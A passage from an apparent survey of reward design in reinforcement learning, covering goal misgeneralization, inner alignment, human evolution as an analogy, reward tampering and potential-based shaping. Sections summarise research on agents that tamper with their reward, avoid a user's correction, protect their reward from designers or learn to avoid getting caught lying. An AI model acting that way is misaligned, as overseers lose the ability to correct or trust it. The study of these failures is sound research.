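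Some of the disagreement must be noise, because with only ten agents per reward, chance would change the rankings even if the true order stayed the same. Booth and colleagues therefore retrained the most extreme cases many more times. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Across 1,000 repetitions, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger out of 400,000, while agents with a discount factor of 0.99 averaged about 13,000, a gap too large to be noise. As in the corridor with the empty box, the far-sighted agents did badly.

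The participants also overfitted, by a fairly lenient measure. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier abandoned a reward that did better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward counted as better if it led to at least 20,000 more steps without hunger, which is 2% of the training time. One participant abandoned a reward that led to about 138,000 such steps with one of the algorithms and submitted one that led to about 1,000.

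Booth and colleagues conclude that designers should define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Designers could then revise the second reward whenever the algorithm changes, as they would a learning rate. Booth and colleagues also suggest choosing the reward and the other settings together, because a reward chosen first may depend on settings that later change. They ran all their experiments in one small grid, so it is unclear how well the near-zero correlations would hold elsewhere.

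A designer who can't retest may prefer a reward that leaves some margin for error. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who adds rewards, within a budget, to influence another agent. The standard solution relies on an exact model of that agent. Because a tiny change in reward can make a completely different policy best, this solution can fail if the agent breaks ties differently, perceives the rewards slightly differently or doesn't quite find its best policy. The paper's solution puts the added rewards well inside the region where the desired policy is best, instead of at its edge. Such a solution exists whenever the leader can get the best result without using the whole budget, and it was more robust in all the paper's tests. It protects against small errors about the agent, but may not protect against larger ones, such as when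 the agent has learned to plan much further ahead.

### When the designer wants something else

If the objective changes, a fixed intrinsic reward continues to reward behaviour that served the old one. Suppose the forager's designer now wants the boxes left shut, so the objective gives −1 for each lid opened, while the intrinsic reward still gives 1. An agent trained only on the intrinsic reward has no reason to stop opening them. If the agent is trained on the sum of both rewards, the outcome depends on the intrinsic reward's weight. With a weight of 0.5, each lid brings a total reward of −0.5 and the agent learns to leave the boxes alone. With a weight of 2, the total is 1 and the agent keeps opening them.

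If a learned reward takes the objective's current signal as an input, as Zheng and colleagues' did, it can adjust to some changes of this kind, but only while someone keeps supplying that signal.

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) examines what an agent can do when its caregiver's reward signal stops, using the model of a child whose caregiver eventually leaves. The agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid with three obstacles, and each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. Reaching a green square gives a reward of 0.4 until the caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent then has only the movement penalty to learn from, and it soon stops going to the green square.

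The alternative agent uses the time with the caregiver to train a second neural network, which predicts the caregiver's reward from the state and the action. The agent then learns from

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the cost of moving, $R_s$ the caregiver's reward, $R_i$ the network's prediction, and $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is there and 0 afterwards. With this internal reward, the agent went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

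The internal reward also worked in harder grids. Agents that had known only one obstacle moved to grids with five, where they continued to learn from the internal reward alone. They did significantly better than agents whose policy was frozen when the caregiver left, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's reward, though a small difference could have gone undetected with only ten runs per condition. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner expected a reward to generalise more easily than a policy, because a reward only has to be correct for one step at a time, while a policy has to produce a whole sequence of correct actions. However, the extra obstacles were of a familiar kind and the goal was still a green square, so the network wasn't tested on anything like the modelling clay in *GIFT*.

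When the network was trained on a twelfth of the data, the agent exploited the network's errors. After the caregiver left, the agent learned to move in loops that the network wrongly scored as rewarding, and its internal reward rose while it reached fewer green squares. More feedback reduces this risk quickly. In these grids, each doubling of the number of observed rewards cut the network's error about tenfold.

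In a final experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when another player reached the goal, which was possible only after the agent moved a boulder out of the way. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder. The network would then learn that moving boulders is the goal, rather than a means of helping the other player.

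These experiments removed the caregiver's signal but never changed the caregiver's wishes, so they don't test what happens when the objective changes. An agent with only its internal reward would have kept seeking green squares even if the caregiver had come to prefer blue ones. The formula does allow correction if the caregiver returned, because $P$ would go back to 1 and the agent would again learn from the caregiver's reward instead of its own prediction.

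## Whether agents come to pursue the reward they are trained on

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents kept seeking green squares because a network kept rewarding them for it. An agent can also pursue something its reward never supported, because training adjusts its policy and value estimates until they earn reward in the places it visits, and many different policies and estimates can do that. For example, the forager had the right reward but had met only red food boxes, so it learned to open red boxes and later kept opening them when they were empty.

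### Two definitions of inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines inner alignment for trained models that are *optimizers*, meaning that they search through possible actions or plans for those that score highest on an objective represented inside the model. The paper calls this objective the *mesa-objective*. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training reward, and *outer alignment* is the problem of making that reward match what the programmers intend. A bonus that leads a forager to an empty box is therefore a failure of outer alignment.

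"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have given the same rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may go to the doors, go to the red objects or do nothing sensible. Its behaviour can't settle whether it has a mesa-objective, meaning an objective it searches for ways to achieve, because a system can reliably produce a result without searching for it. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, not because the cap did.

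Jan Leike gives a more concrete version in *What is inner alignment?*, using RL², a method that trains a recurrent policy across many tasks. Suppose the policy never receives the reward as an input. The designer still uses the reward to update the policy after each task, but within a task the policy must judge how well it is doing from its observations alone. To do well, it has to learn some representation of the reward function, usually one that is hard to find inside the network. The policy is misaligned if this implicit reward doesn't match the desired one on the tasks it meets after training.

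Leike illustrates this with slot machines that display numbers instead of paying out. Suppose each machine displays a single number $o$, and the hidden payout is $o(2-o)$. If all the numbers in training lie between 0 and 1, a higher number always means a higher payout, so the policy may learn to prefer higher numbers. It would then choose a machine that displays 3 over one that displays 1, and get a payout of −3 instead of 1.

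Leike's remedy is to retrain the policy on the new tasks. This requires a reward that the designer trusts on those tasks, a way to notice that the tasks have changed, and safe behaviour until the retraining takes effect.

### What a separate reward network makes visible

Zheng and colleagues' method puts the reward in its own network, so the designer can examine it separately, which isn't possible with an RL² policy. The designer can feed the network a history in which the agent reaches object B and read the reward it outputs. If the network still penalises B in a world where B has become valuable, the designer can find this out before training any agent there.

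Hubinger and colleagues set such methods aside because their concern is models that become optimizers even though no one set that as the task. But the learned reward poses the same problem in a visible form, since it too may diverge from the designer's objective outside training.

The new agent then learns its own policy and value estimates from the rewards it receives, and these may not match the reward network in unfamiliar situations. The forager that learned to seek red boxes had a correct reward, so no test of that reward would have revealed the mistake.

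### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this failure in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents on simple video games with randomly generated levels, then changed one feature of the levels.

| Game | Rewarded for | Levels in training | Levels in the test | What the agent did |
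|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | Yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
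| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In each game, the agent kept its skills, such as dodging enemies and finding its way through mazes, but used them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. Unlike reward-hacking agents, these agents scored badly on the reward they were trained on. In the last game, the agent treated keys as an end rather than a means, even though it had never been rewarded for collecting one.

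Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ in the new environment. It counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and

$$\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left side covers agents pursuing possible rewards $R$, and the right side covers arbitrary policies $d$ that need not pursue anything. The $\eta$ terms express how plausible each reward or policy was beforehand. In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability above 0.999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed. It gave about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random once off it. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. It also shows only that a goal explains the path well, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate an optimizer inside the network.

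The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its actions and a critic that estimated the value of each state. The critic gave its highest values to states at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before this wall, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to give the end wall a high value, but neither had learned about the coin. Predicting the agent's behaviour from its value estimates would therefore have given the wrong answer.

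This failure can occur only if the training levels are varied enough to teach real skills and some proxy correlates with the reward during training but not later. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the reward or that are achieved more often. They cite Singh and colleagues' finding that limited agents often do better on the true reward when they train on a proxy. An intrinsic reward is useful to a designer because the agent can earn it early and often, and the same property makes it easy for an agent to learn a proxy the designer didn't intend.

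### Removing the ambiguity

More varied training helps if it separates the reward from the proxy. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. In the cheese maze, however, agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that let an agent keep learning in the test levels without reward, after which it pursued the coin correctly.

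A designer can also change how much weight training gives each level. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in 1% of levels, and an agent that always runs right never gets it there. If each coin is worth 1, the agent averages 0.99 and the best possible agent averages 1, so training on the average does little to correct the behavior. The agent's *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible score on a given level, is 1 on each unusual level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximizes the average score, but not training that approximately minimizes the worst expected regret.

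In its grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. The guarantee can't cover levels the designer's generator never produces.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and plan how to reach them. It adds an estimator that rejects targets the agent can't reach, which removes some mistaken goals as a by-product. The estimator presumably wouldn't reject the right-hand wall in CoinRun, since the agent can reach it easily.

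### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human evolution shows how training for a goal can fail to instil it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as summarised in *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, they reason that evolution selected people for reproduction alone, yet people happily use condoms, so there is little reason to expect better from training an AI. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks readers whether they would agree to die and have their atoms rebuilt into something that spread their genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who cared above all about genetic fitness would eagerly accept.

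The mismatch can stay small for a long time. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gives the example of a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led our ancestors to eat well but leads people today to eat Oreos. Soares expects the helpfulness of present AI systems to break down similarly once they have more options.

The argument from evolution assumes that evolution selected for one thing, that people pursue other things, and that training an AI is similar enough for the result to carry over. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the second assumption, arguing that human intelligence has been an enormous success by the measure evolution selected for. But a large population doesn't show that people are trying to produce one. According to a comment on another critique, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the human birth rate is well above chance and well below the maximum,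 but the comment leaves open whether that counts as alignment.

Most of the dispute is about comparing evolution to AI training. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that contraception is not a case of a system trained in one environment and used in another. People today start learning afresh in the modern environment, so they and their ancestors are separate training runs on different data. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution selects genomes, and a genome can't specify an abstract goal that every adult will hold whatever their upbringing. Training adjusts the network itself, which is an easier task, so evolution's failure is weak evidence about training. The essay accepts only that a selection process can produce creatures whose goals differ from what the process selected for.

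Pope and Alex Turner prefer to compare AI training with how a person's reward circuitry shapes their values over a lifetime. They find this comparison more hopeful because most people come to care about friends, family and projects rather than devoting their lives to stimulating their own reward circuitry. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward changes an agent during training but need not be what the trained agent aims for. On this view, a reward can produce good values even if it would be unsafe to maximise. The comparison is limited because people start with a particular set of innate drives, and nobody knows how much the values they learn depend on those drives.

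Pope also says that forecasters shouldn't cite evolution at all once they know the mechanism behind the human case doesn't apply to AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since these always differ from new cases in some mechanism.

### Which link evolution tests

Pope's main objection is that developers don't train AI through an outer search over learners that each start from scratch and then disappear. That is true of ordinary training, but a search for intrinsic rewards is very similar to such an outer search. Evolution corresponds to the designer's search, reproduction to the objective, and the pleasures of food and sex to the intrinsic rewards.

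On this view, contraception and Oreos are mainly evidence about the link between the objective and the reward. Someone who eats Oreos is pursuing what the brain rewards, but that reward no longer serves fitness. Hubinger and colleagues, however, use evolution to illustrate inner alignment, because they treat evolution as the training process and the brain as the trained optimizer. They offer it only as an "evocative analogy".

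The imbalance between inner and outer updates, which Pope blames for the human outcome, is also much smaller in artificial searches. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years before evolution makes one. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, each update to the reward drew on five policy updates in each of 64 lifetimes, or 320 in all. An outer loop that updates the reward this often has far more opportunity to correct it, but only for failures that occur in the environments it uses.

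### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Addictive drugs provide clearer evidence of how reward relates to what people pursue. Steven Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that the brain's reward function would favour taking such a drug, yet many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. They plan using learned estimates of value, which are unfavourable for taking the drug. Some people with an addiction take medication that makes the drug less rewarding, in effect editing their own reward function.

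Byrnes counts this as goal misgeneralization because the learned values differ from the reward. Turner and Pope can cite the same behaviour as a sign that learners need not pursue reward. It is reassuring for a designer who fears that an agent will seize control of its reward, but worrying for one who relies on the reward to control the agent. It also exposes a weakness in Leike's remedy, because retraining corrects an agent's values only after it has acted, which is too late if it planned to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its reward.

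Byrnes calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. If overseers penalise every lie they detect, the agent gets the same rewards as it would if they penalised getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent trained this way to learn to avoid getting caught. People often behave decently when nobody is watching, and Byrnes attributes this to rewards that respond to thoughts. For example, thinking about a friend's suffering is unpleasant even when the friend is far away.

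Such a reward has to survive further learning. If a spider were unpleasant only while in view, people would learn to just close their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain trains a detector for other people while they are present and stops updating it when they are not. The detector still responds to thoughts of absent people, so those thoughts carry a reward or a penalty. The network that stood in for the absent caregiver in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments worked similarly.

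Byrnes counts curiosity bonuses among the few existing rewards that aren't behaviorist, meaning that they depend on the agent's internal state. Rewarding a language model for its own certainty also depends on internal state, and models learned to raise that reward while becoming less accurate. So it isn't enough for a reward to depend on thoughts. It also matters which thoughts the reward responds to and whether training can distort them. Byrnes also sees a dilemma about when to stop updating an agent's values. If the updates continue, the agent learns to exploit every error in the reward, but if they stop early, its misunderstandings remain. Byrnes's proposal relies on a theory of the brain and a kind of AI that nobody has built, and it doesn't yet include a finished reward function.

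### Agents that can alter their own reward

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. The CoinRun agent was not a reward optimizer, because it ran past the coin that would have earned its reward. Turner's argument that training need not produce reward optimizers covers policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. It does not extend to agents that plan by predicting their own future rewards, as Sorg and colleagues' agents did, because such an agent would alter its reward function if it predicted that this would bring more reward.

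Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study when agents have a reason to do this. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in place at step $t$ and $S_t$ the state. At step $k$, a standard agent chooses actions to maximise the first of these sums, and a *current-reward agent* maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

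The current-reward agent judges every future state by the reward function it has now, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber. Suppose the forager earns 1 per meal and finds a switch that changes its reward to 10 on every step, whatever it does. Pressing the switch takes one step. A standard agent predicts a total reward of 9,990 from pressing it and 500 from eating, so it presses. A current-reward agent counts only the meals that would follow, so it gains nothing from pressing the switch.

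The agent's predictions about its own later behaviour also matter. One version, which Everitt and colleagues call *TI-considering* (TI for time inconsistency), takes into account that a new reward function would change what it does. It predicts that after pressing the switch it would have no reason to eat, so it protects its present reward function, even from the designer. The *TI-ignoring* version plans as if it would always follow its present reward function. It expects 499 meals if it presses the switch and 500 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone, but it has no reason to stop the designer from changing the reward function.

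Everitt and colleagues compare the agents in a grid where the designer wants diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and certain squares let the agent change the reward itself.

| Agent | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets the reward to favour both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
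| TI-ignoring | Lets the user correct the reward and collects diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. First, the reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the reward for a future state must depend only on that state, not on which reward function is in place by then. For the TI-considering agent to have no motive except preserving its reward, the reward function must also carry no information about how the environment will change. Otherwise, the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction.

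Designers can instead have the agent treat their feedback as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward. The agent then has a reason to make the feedback more informative, but not to steer it towards an easier reward. It might still get information by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user. If it has a wrong model of how feedback relates to the designer's wishes, it may dismiss a valid correction.

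An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can still feed that function false information, for example by taping a picture of diamonds over its camera. Metoyer's agents could reset their internal needs without meeting them. Doing so left the reward formula unchanged, so such an agent would have had just as much reason to do it. To address false observations, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, which works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

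Their analysis shows which actions would bring an agent more reward, but not what a trained network will actually pursue. They leave incentives that arise from intrinsic rewards to future work, though one follows from their framework. When an outer loop adjusts an intrinsic reward during the agent's life, as in Zheng and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the agent's behaviour helps determine its later rewards. A standard agent that could foresee those adjustments would have an incentive to make its future reward easier to earn.

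## Reward forms that leave the best policy unchanged

A search can reject a harmful reward only after some agent has behaved badly under it, and only in the environments the search uses. Some added rewards don't need this test, because their form guarantees they can't change which policies are best. The simplest of these rewards an agent for moving to a more promising state and penalizes it for moving back.

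### Potential-based shaping

A *potential* $\Phi$ gives every state a score, such as its closeness to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied an agent that receives the discounted change in this score on top of the objective's reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that this addition, called *potential-based shaping*, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that almost everything cancels. Over $T$ steps the added rewards come to

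$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state between the first and last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, discounting shrinks $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ to zero. Every policy's return from $s_0$ then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the entire ranking of policies stays the same.

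For example, a loop could have three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 1 and 2. A plain bonus gives a reward of 1 for each step to a higher potential and nothing for the step from C back to A.

| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C to A | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| One lap, discounted from A | 2 (1.9 if γ = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

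A lap with the potential-based reward earns 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 without discounting, and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The plain bonus gives a positive total reward on every lap. Suppose C also has an exit that earns 5 on the objective and ends the agent's life. With the plain bonus and $\gamma$ still 0.9, walking straight to the exit returns 5.95 and circling forever returns about 7.0, so the best policy never leaves. With the potential-based reward and a potential of 0 at the exit, walking to the exit returns 4.05 and circling returns 0, the same as under the objective alone. Randløv and Alstrøm had the problem with a plain bonus in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles and collected a reward for moving towards its goal.

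*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that this form is necessary. If the designer knows nothing else about the environment, any other addition could make a bad policy optimal in some environment. More changes are safe in a given task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all of them. The forager's bonus for opening boxes was safe at a weight of 0.5 but not at a weight of 2.

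The guarantee also holds only if the agent discounts at the rate used in the formula. If the designer computes the loop's rewards with $\gamma = 1$ and the agent uses 0.9, each lap from A earns 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 = 0.28, so the agent again gains reward by circling.

A mismatch can also help. Ng and colleagues suggest using the value of each state under the best policy as its potential. For the forager at $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 4.74 in front of a closed food box and 5.26 in front of an opened one. Opening the box then earns 0.9 × 5.26 − 4.74 = 0, while waiting earns −0.47, so even the myopic forager, whose own discount factor is 0, opens the box and eats. But a designer who knows these values has already solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess.

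Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting the agent's initial value estimates appropriately. Sutton and Barto had recommended giving the agent hints through these estimates.

When an agent's lifetime has a fixed length, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ no longer vanishes, so the reward needs a correction. In the loop without discounting, an agent that finishes in C keeps 2 extra points, which gives it a reason to finish there. Grześ proposed in 2017 to set the potential to zero at the last step, which removes any leftover points.

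### Curiosity bonuses as loans

The 1999 theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, so it does not cover curiosity bonuses. A count bonus also depends on past visits, and random network distillation (RND) computes its bonus with a network that is still being trained. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any ordinary reward into potential-based form, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the conversion can change the best policy. Their alternative, PIES, shrinks the added reward to zero during training.

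Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, in effect turn the bonus into a loan. Their method is called potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. In an episode of $N$ steps, the agent receives its bonus $F_t$ as usual until the last step, when it pays everything back with interest:

$$F'_t = F_t \;\text{ before the last step}, \qquad F'_{N-1} = -\left( \frac{F_0}{\gamma^{N-1}} + \frac{F_1}{\gamma^{N-2}} + \cdots + \frac{F_{N-2}}{\gamma} \right)$$

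With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 on the first of 100 steps leads to a penalty of about 2.7 on the last. Discounted back to the first step, this penalty exactly cancels the bonus. At any step, therefore, all future bonuses cancel against their own penalties. Only the penalties for earlier bonuses remain, and no later action can change them.

The argument works only if a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Bonuses based on counts, prediction errors and RND meet this condition, but Forbes and colleagues exclude most empowerment bonuses.

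Deducting the bonuses at the end of an episode gives the agent small positive rewards throughout and then a large negative one, often just as it reaches the goal, so it may learn to assign the goal a low value. To counter this, a normalised version subtracts the running average of past bonuses from each new one, which brings the expected deduction to about zero.

In Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the repayment can come at any time. Let $m_{t,i}$ be the share of the bonus from step $i$ that the agent repays at step $t$. The general form, *generalized reward matching*, is

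$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^{\,i-t} F_i \, m_{t,i}$$

The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no repayment may come before the bonus. The condition about later actions still applies. If the agent repays everything immediately, the bonus disappears, and if it repays everything on the last step, the method is PBIM. The paper also proves that, within the class it considers, every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies is a repayment schedule of this kind.

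The main test was a grid where an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal, for a reward of 1. The bonus was $\alpha / n$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a position in the current episode. Such a bonus can make delay worthwhile. Next to the goal, on a square the agent has visited once, waiting a step reduces the value of the goal reward by $1-\gamma$ and adds a bonus of $\alpha/2$. At the weaker setting in the table, the loss is 0.01 and the gain is 0.0025. At the stronger one, the loss is 0.005 and the gain is 0.0125, so the agent should wait.

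The table gives the average number of steps to the goal after training, with training time in millions of steps in brackets. An agent that never reaches the goal uses all 640 steps.

| Added reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95) | Did not learn |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 (1.46) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| Repaid at the end | 37.1 (2.29) | Did not learn |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
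| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 36.8 (1.85) | 38.0 (1.19) |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 36.9 (0.87) | 37.5 (1.67) |

At the stronger setting, the agents needed a bonus to learn at all, but with the plain bonus they took more steps than necessary. Repaying the bonus within a few steps removed nearly all of the delay. With normalised repayment at the end, agents still took about 13 more steps than they needed, even though the theorem implies that this delay is not optimal. The theorem concerns the best policy, which these agents had not found. Forbes and colleagues describe a trade-off in the timing of repayment, since an agent repaid quickly may soon learn that the bonus is worthless and ignore it, while an agent repaid late may be misled by the bonus for too long.

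In a second test, the agent had to walk along a cliff without falling off. It never reached the goal with the plain RND bonus or with unnormalised PBIM. With normalised PBIM, it did as well as with no bonus. On a much longer cliff, where agents without a bonus struggled, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly higher returns, but no agent learned to reach the goal reliably.

### Bonuses that may depend on the action

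The results on small grids did not carry over to Montezuma's Revenge. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same methods on that game with the RND bonus, and none of them beat the plain bonus.

PBIM never scored a point, because the amount it subtracts to offset a bonus grows exponentially with the delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, offsetting a bonus of 1 from the first of 1,000 steps means subtracting about 23,000 at the last step. Of the other schedules, offsetting each bonus one step later worked best, but it still scored significantly less than the plain bonus. PIES, set to reduce the bonus to zero halfway through training, did well at first, but its score dropped quickly as the bonus ran out and never recovered.

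Potential-based methods make the total bonus independent of what the agent does next, which is stricter than necessary. A bonus can favour some actions over others as long as it never reverses their ranking under the objective. The 2025 method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus only when it would otherwise reverse that ranking.

Let $V_E$ be the return on the objective that the agent can expect under its current policy, and $Q_E$ the return if it first takes the action in question. Let $V_I$ be the return it can expect from the bonus, and $V_I(s')$ the same from the next state. ADOPS computes

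$$\Omega = V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F$$

and adds a correction to the bonus $F$:

$$F' = F + \begin{cases} \min(0,\; \Omega - \varepsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E \\ \max(0,\; \Omega) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E \end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. $\Omega$ is the room the bonus has left before the action looks as good overall as the current policy.

Suppose the current policy yields 10 on the objective and 3 in bonuses, for a total of 13. Another action yields 8 on the objective, with a bonus of 4 now and 2 later, for a total of 14, so the agent would choose the worse action. Here $\Omega = 2 + 3 - 2 - 4 = -1$, so ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus from 4 to just under 3, which brings the action's total just below 13. If the immediate bonus had been 2, the total would have been 12 and ADOPS would not have changed it.

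The method doesn't require episodes, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions. However, it requires correct values, and its proof assumes that training settles only on "stable" policies, roughly those that changing one action in one state would not clearly improve. In practice, the networks that estimate the values are unreliable early in training, so a variant called ADOPES phases in the correction.

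All the ADOPS versions scored higher on average than the plain bonus, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for ADOPES (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method). This is modest evidence because they tried three versions on one game. The evidence that PBIM fails comes from a single run of each version, but the failure is easy to believe given the formula.

### What information is worth

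These repairs start from an existing bonus and limit the harm it can do. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) first ask what a good bonus should measure. They describe learning as a decision problem, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Its state includes everything the agent has observed so far, and each of its policies is a whole learning algorithm. The best policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given the prior probability of each possible environment.

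In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that yields a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 90% chance of being permanently empty and a 10% chance of yielding 150 on every step. Each move between the plants gives a reward of −5. With $\gamma = 0.95$, staying on the weed is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600 on average. Many standard algorithms choose actions as if they would learn nothing along the way. A caterpillar using one of them evaluates moving to the bush as if it would stay there whatever it found. That is worth only 280 on average, so it never leaves the weed.

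A bonus for exploring can correct this mistake. Lidayan and colleagues split the value of the agent's situation into two parts. With $s$ for the physical state, $h$ for the history so far and $h_0$ for the history at the start,

$$V(s,h) = \underbrace{V(s,h) - V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

The *value of opportunity* is what being in a place is worth to an agent that has learned nothing yet. The *value of information* is what the agent's experience adds to that. If the caterpillar on the weed were told what the bush holds, its expected return would rise from 600 to about 662, so the information is worth about 62 on average.

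Bonuses based on counts, prediction errors or information gain serve as proxies for the value of information. Rewards for being near the goal and penalties for surprising events serve as proxies for the value of opportunity. Penalizing surprise suits a robot surgeon, but it can make an agent in a safe maze keep facing a wall instead of exploring.

A bonus misleads the agent when it poorly measures the value it stands for. The noisy television keeps producing a prediction-error bonus, but seeing static doesn't help the agent get more reward later, so its value of information is zero. Information gain also rewards the agent for learning facts it will never use, and their value of information is zero too.

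### Potentials over the whole history

If the state includes the history, so can the potential. The shaping reward becomes

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

and $\phi$ can score what the agent has learned as well as where it is. Lidayan and colleagues prove a counterpart of the 1999 theorem. An added reward guarantees that the best learning algorithm stays the best, whatever the range of environments, if and only if it has this form.

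The theorem applies to meta-learning, where an outer loop trains a learning algorithm over many short lives. The outer loop receives the added reward, and the inner agent observes only the real reward. In the test, each life was ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. Early in training the agents switched machines too often, so the researchers set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first.

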